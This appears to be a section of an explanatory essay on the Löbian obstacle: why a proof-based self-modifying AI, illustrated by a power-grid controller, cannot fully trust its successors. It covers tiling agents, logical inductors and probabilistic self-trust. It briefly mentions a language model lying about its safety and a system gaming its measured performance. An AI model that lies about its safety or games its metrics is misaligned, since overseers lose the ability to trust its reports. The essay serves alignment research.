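Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only if it can prove that the action meets its goal. Suppose the grid system works this way, using T, and considers replacing itself with a faster version that also uses T and follows the same rule. It can't predict the orders that the new version will give, but it knows that the new version will give an order b only after proving that b is safe. To approve the replacement, it has to show for every order b that

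T ⊢ □Safe(b) → Safe(b)

Löb's theorem implies that T would then prove Safe(b) for every order b, including an order to cut off every hospital. T can't do this if it proves only true statements about safety and some orders are unsafe. The system therefore can't approve the new version, even if it is an exact copy of the system, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. *Seeking Collaborators* describes the wider problem as finding properties that "tile", which an agent that has them will preserve whenever it modifies itself.

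The obstacle arises when the old version must approve the new version's judgments in advance. If the new version sends a complete proof that one particular order is safe, the old version can check it line by line and then has a proof of its own. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting one judgment from affirming every judgment that a second agent might make. It also considers reducing the second agent to an assistant that proves theorems but never acts. That avoids the obstacle, but in a storm the new version would have to wait for the old one to check each order, which removes much of the benefit of its speed.

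### Successors with weaker proof systems

The old version can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Given a system T₀, T₁ adds the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust the proofs of one that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. After ten replacements, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows only a thousand replacements, far short of the billion rewrites that Yudkowsky had in mind.

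Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength. But letting each agent trust the next too freely causes other failures, such as what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the grid system has to replace a worn circuit breaker on some night, and may leave the job to the next night's version if it can prove that the replacement will happen eventually. The next version will act, or wait, only if it has proved that the replacement will happen. If tonight's version trusts that proof, it can conclude that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so the breaker is never replaced. The ban on full self-trust therefore matters in practice, because an agent that gets around it carelessly can prove something false.

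### Trust with a margin of error

Löb's proof needs certainty at each step. An agent that considers □P → P 99% likely has not proved it, so the theorem does not force the agent to accept P. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic preservation results for agents that maximise expected value under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

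Using probabilities brings back a paradox if a system knows its own probabilities exactly. Take the sentence "this system gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the system gives the sentence 0.3 and knows this, it knows that the sentence is true and should give it 1. If the system gives the sentence 0.8 and knows this, it knows that the sentence is false and should give it 0. Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed in 2013 that a small margin of error in the system's knowledge of its own probabilities removes the contradiction. The system then gives the sentence exactly 0.5 and can be certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it cannot be certain whether the probability is below 0.5.

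A suitable assignment of probabilities provably exists, but no program can compute it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that a probability function giving 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one cannot even be defined within arithmetic. Such a definition would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved arithmetic cannot do. A usable remedy therefore has to leave some mathematical questions uncertain.

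*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that a system could adopt, without contradiction, the principle that whatever it proves has probability 1. This principle is weaker than "whatever I prove is true", because a statement with probability 1 can still be false. An agent could then be completely confident in a successor's proofs but still have no proof that the successor's orders are safe.

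### The self-trust of logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it computes for longer. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The program is a "logical inductor" if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. If the program regularly underrated some kind of statement, a trader could profit by buying those shares, so a logical inductor has to correct its regular mistakes.

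Such a reasoner learns to trust its own axioms, T, in a limited way. For any function f that a program can calculate, however fast it grows, the probability the reasoner assigns on day n to T having no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The probability it assigns to T having no contradiction of any length never approaches 1 or 0. A naive program could also trust T, by trusting every system until somebody found a contradiction. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors, unlike that program, learn to distrust inconsistent systems in good time even if the shortest contradiction is very long.

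For the grid, imagine a program that simulates the system's orders and stops only if a hospital loses power. Suppose the simulated system never cuts off a hospital, but T can't prove this. A logical inductor will never be certain that the program runs forever, but it will learn to assign almost no probability to the program stopping within any number of steps that the engineers can specify by such a rule.

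Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. For example, a logical inductor learns to give a statement a probability of about 70% or more, conditional on its later self giving it more than 70%. This resembles the condition Skyrms used for the value of information. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the reasoner gets only limited-precision access to its later beliefs, which again avoids the paradox.

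Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so engineers can't tell whether its self-trust is justified on day 1,000. It also makes no decisions. Its beliefs improve because it keeps receiving proofs, but proofs about arithmetic can't establish whether a hospital should take priority over a factory.

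### Later work on the obstacle

The same problem arises in standard theories of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. In the logics S4 and S5, whatever an agent knows is true, so □P → P holds for every P, and Löb's theorem then yields every P. KD45, a logic of belief, assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction, and with Löb's theorem this assumption itself leads to a contradiction. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency while keeping a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

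*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the obstacle and aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. A program can in principle run the successor for that period and observe what it does, but this does not establish how the successor will behave afterwards. If the engineers simulate one year of the grid and the first severe cold spell comes in the second year, the test will not show how the successor handles it.

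Even if the obstacle were overcome, the system's goal would still have to be chosen. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The paper also shows that even if a system never changes its goals, optimising its measured performance can lower its true performance, as in the repair logs example.

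These results matter less for systems that do not act on proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributed AI's recent success to a shift from logic to statistical learning. A language model that answers "yes, I am safe" has not tried to prove this from axioms, so Löb's theorem does not explain why the answer may be worthless. Roxanne's mistake explains this better, as does the possibility that the model is wrong or lying.

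### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that a system is unreliable. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but set theory can prove it, and hardly any mathematician doubts it. Engineers can also use a stronger system than T to prove that T's theorems about safety are true. They then rely on the stronger system, which can't prove its own consistency either, so at some point they have to accept axioms for reasons other than proof.

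The theorems also allow a system to prove particular facts about itself. The grid system could prove in T that its code sends orders to the switches only through the gate program. It can't prove the general claim that all of its proofs, including those it has yet to find, are sound. An engineer who needs only the fact about the gate can just check that proof.

An outside check does not have to be more sophisticated than the system it checks. A proof that T is consistent requires axioms that go beyond T's, but a physical test does not. A dipstick is cruder than a fuel gauge, and an engineer who trips a breaker to see whether the lights go out may have a far simpler model of the grid than the system has. Both tests are informative because a fault in the gauge or the system would not change their results.
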